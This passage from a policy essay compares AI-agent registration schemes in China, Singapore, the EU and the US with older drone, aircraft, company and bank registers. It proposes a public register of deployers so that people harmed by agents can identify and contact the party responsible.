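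Oversight is weak as well. Each agency can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a complete trace, and the system doesn't notify the person officials have identified. He and colleagues conclude that the design is defensible only where courts credibly restrain the authorities, and they decline to judge whether China meets that condition. The design relies on a national online identity service that has faced similar doubts. Lemos (2025), in *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns*, reported fears of greater government control. The Paypers' *China launches cyber ID system despite privacy concerns* also cites a claim, from an article published by a public security bureau, that pilots had cut the collection of user data by 89%. Both can be right, since the service may reduce what companies learn about people while allowing the state to learn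 more.

The design might also do little to help someone with a private grievance. He and his colleagues argue that victims get a remedy when an act can be traced to a legally responsible person, and their examples include breach of contract. But they also warn that tracing, if it began with serious crime, might wrongly spread to other uses, including civil disputes. The plumber's dispute is civil, and if the authorities refused to start a trace for him, he would be no better off than Shambaugh.

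The builders wrote their paper before the public launch, scheduled for the third quarter of 2026, so it has no figures on use. They promise to publish counts or ranges for misuse and traces later, including unfavourable results, as far as government data rules allow. They add that few traces could mean that the system deters wrongdoing or that hardly anyone uses it.

### Singapore and the European Union

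Singapore's framework for agents, which IMDA published in January 2026, is voluntary and creates no national list. IMDA wants organisations to give their agents identities, which would in effect create a private register. That register would help the directory find the right Nora among fifty, but the plumber would have to know about the directory before he could ask it.

Singapore then sought wider agreement. At a meeting there in May, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies in the United States and China, agreed on ten principles for managing agents. One is traceable identity, which means other parties should be able to check which agent they are dealing with, attribute its acts afterwards and step in when it goes wrong. The contributors want credentials that cover a limited purpose, expire, and stay with the agent that received them. They also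 divide up the work. For example, the agent's builder designs the credentials, and the deployer renews or withdraws them. This advice is sensible but voluntary, and it gives victims no way to look anything up.

The European Union's database under the AI Act is closer to an ordinary public register. A provider must enter its contact details and a description of each AI system meant for certain high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Public authorities must also register when they use such a system. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on policing and migration go into a closed section. A provider that fails to register risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

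These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council both backed moving the date to 2 December 2027. Even then, Nora wouldn't appear in the register, because posting on a message board isn't a high-risk use. If the directory used an agent to screen job applicants instead, a rejected applicant could find the system's provider there, but not the directory, because private companies don't have to register the systems they use.

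### How older registers have performed

Drones are a close comparison to AI agents because they are cheap, numerous and often far from whoever controls them. Since 2015 the FAA has required people in the United States to register drones that weigh more than 250 grams. Registration costs $5 for three years, and one number covers all of a hobbyist's drones. The FAA had about 800,000 registrations by 2025, but that figure is a poor measure of compliance because nobody knows how many owners never registered.

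In 2024 the FAA also began to enforce Remote ID, which requires most registered drones to broadcast a number, their position and usually the operator's position. Anyone nearby with a suitable app can read the broadcast, but only the FAA can match the number to an owner and give the owner's name to the police. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that many police forces knew little about Remote ID and that the FAA had no system for giving them quick access to owners' names. Between October 2022 and June 2024 the FAA proposed $341,413 in penalties against 27 drone operators. Those cases covered many kinds of unsafe flying, so registration may have helped the FAA with only some of them.

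The register of full-sized aircraft is much older, but the FAA has had trouble keeping it accurate. In 2010 the FAA admitted that about a third of its 357,000 records were questionable, often because owners had moved or sold the aircraft. It then began requiring owners to renew their registrations. In 2020 the GAO found that the FAA still generally accepted applicants' claims about their identity and ownership without checking them. Some foreign owners register through American trusts, and reporters found more than 1,000 aircraft registered to two post office boxes in one small Texas town.

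Company registers show how easily people can enter false names if nobody checks. Since 2016 British companies have had to list the people who ultimately control them. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness found that about 4,000 of the listed owners were under two years old. That year Kevin Brewer became the first person convicted of filing false information with the company register. He had named politicians as directors without their consent to show how easy it was, and the court ordered him to pay more than £12,000. Identity checks became compulsory only in November 2025.

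The United States built a confidential register of company owners and then gave up most of it. When the rule took effect in 2024, the Treasury expected about 32.6 million companies to report. About 10 million had reported by early December, a month before the main deadline. In March 2025, after several lawsuits, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, including those that had already filed. It expected the rule to still cover roughly 12,000 foreign companies a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the original number.

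Banks have had to check customers' identities for decades, and they can face large penalties for failing to do so. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and agreed to pay about $3 billion. American financial firms filed 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. Tax crime investigators have said that more than 80% of the cases they recommended for prosecution involved someone who appeared in a bank report, but that doesn't prove the report led them to the suspect. The US Government Accountability Office found that police and other agencies had looked at only about 5% of reports on large cash transactions over ten years. A United Nations study in 2011 estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money.

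Registration seems better at helping an investigator who already has a suspect or an account than at preventing crime. It works best when someone other than the registrant must check the details and is penalized for failing to. Warner's plan to accept self-attestation looks weak by that standard. China's face check is stronger at the start, but each person takes it only once and can then register any number of agents.

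### Objections and replies

People who intend harm will either leave their agents unregistered or pay someone else to register them. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified accounts, because other systems that require real names have produced such markets. If a fraudster paid a student to register an agent, the five-step trace would work as designed but lead to the student instead of the fraudster.

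This is a serious limit, but much harm comes from people who would have registered. OpenAI and Anthropic did not want to hide their agents, and MJ Rathbun's operator might have registered too. Services could also refuse unregistered agents, just as they could refuse agents without delegation tokens, but an agent that publishes on its operator's own website may never be checked.

The number of registrations is a problem only for some types of register. A national list of every running copy would face the flood of registrations that McGuinness warned of, and many short-lived helper agents would have stopped before an official reviewed their registration. He and his colleagues let helpers share the parent agent's key, which avoids new registrations, but then no one can tell from a signature which helper acted. A register of deployers avoids the flood because each deployer registers only once,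 just as one number covers all of a hobbyist's drones. The deployer can track each running copy in its own logs.

Privacy is harder to protect. A single registered number would let websites link an agent's requests even without knowing the person's name, which is the danger Flanagan described. He and his colleagues concede that the resulting profile can identify the person, for example when an agent books one household's appointments. The State Information Center can also link all the agents that belong to one person. A register could reduce this risk by giving an agent a different number for each service.

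Who can look up the name matters as much as what information the website receives. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that giving the public access to the names of companies' owners interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest could still ask for them. A similar rule would suit individuals who run agents. Businesses have a weaker claim to secrecy, and He and colleagues say that organisations' identities are largely a matter of public record. Protecting someone who uses an agent to book a doctor's appointment is little reason to hide the directory's name from the plumber.

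Small companies and hobbyists may find registration harder than large firms do. Under Warner's bill, a large provider could pay for certification and then be presumed to comply, while a student with a home-made agent probably couldn't. If China makes its codes compulsory, SESEC expects foreign agents will need them to operate there. But registration needn't be expensive, as the $5 drone fee shows. Warner's bill would also stop large platforms from shutting out rivals' agents, and lawmakers could exempt agents that only read public pages. The Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source software, has announced a naming service for agents that builds on the internet's existing domain names. This could make identifiers cheap, although owning a domain name doesn't prove who someone is.

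A registration badge may also make people trust an agent too much. A summary from Senator Warner's office (2026) describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents", but under the draft an agent could be listed on the basis of its provider's own attestation. Web browsers had a similar problem with the padlock icon, which meant only that a connection was encrypted. When Google tested people's understanding in 2021, only 11% knew precisely what the icon meant, and Google later removed it from Chrome's address bar. A register of agents would do better to show a plain label, such as "operated by" and a company's name, than a mark of approval.

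The badge could also mislead people about responsibility. He and colleagues write that "a person who never links an agent is not responsible for it". This would be a perverse legal rule, because people could escape responsibility simply by staying off the register. Their account of paid stand-ins shows the opposite danger, that a court might look no further than the registered person and miss the fraudster. Registration should therefore count as evidence of who runs an agent, but either side should be able to challenge it, and failure to register should never be a defence.

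### The design that best meets the three-part test

None of these schemes would help the plumber with every step: finding someone, learning what went wrong, and getting both payment and a repair. The EU database is the best for finding someone because the public can search it, but it leaves out Nora and most private deployers. The AI AGENT Act does best on records, but it gives them to the wrong person for his purposes. The Chinese design protects individuals well from businesses but would make him depend on officials. Singapore's approach could help the directory find the right log, but only after he had found the directory. None of the schemes guarantees that money is available.

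A register of deployers would serve victims best. Each business that lets an agent publish, spend money or change other people's systems would give its legal name and a staffed address, which anyone could look up. Individual deployers would give the same details, but these would stay sealed until a court ordered their release, including in a civil case, and the register would then notify the individual. Deployers would keep identifiers for single agents in their own logs, as IMDA recommends, and would have to preserve the relevant logs as soon as anyone complained. To register agents that could cause large losses, deployers would have to prove they were insured. The algorithmic corporation would also have a publicly identified owner, but a register wouldn't require deployers to form new companies and wouldn't limit what victims can claim.

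Warner's bill could become something like this with a few changes. Congress could add deployers to the register, open it to the public, let outsiders who are harmed complain, and stop users from deleting records that somebody has complained about. The bill would also have to cover smaller platforms and agents that use an ordinary browser, which would bring in many more people and make the privacy protections more important.

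With such a register, the message board could have displayed the directory's name beside Nora's post. The plumber could have written to a person at the directory on the first day, and the directory would have had to keep the log that showed the mix-up of surnames.
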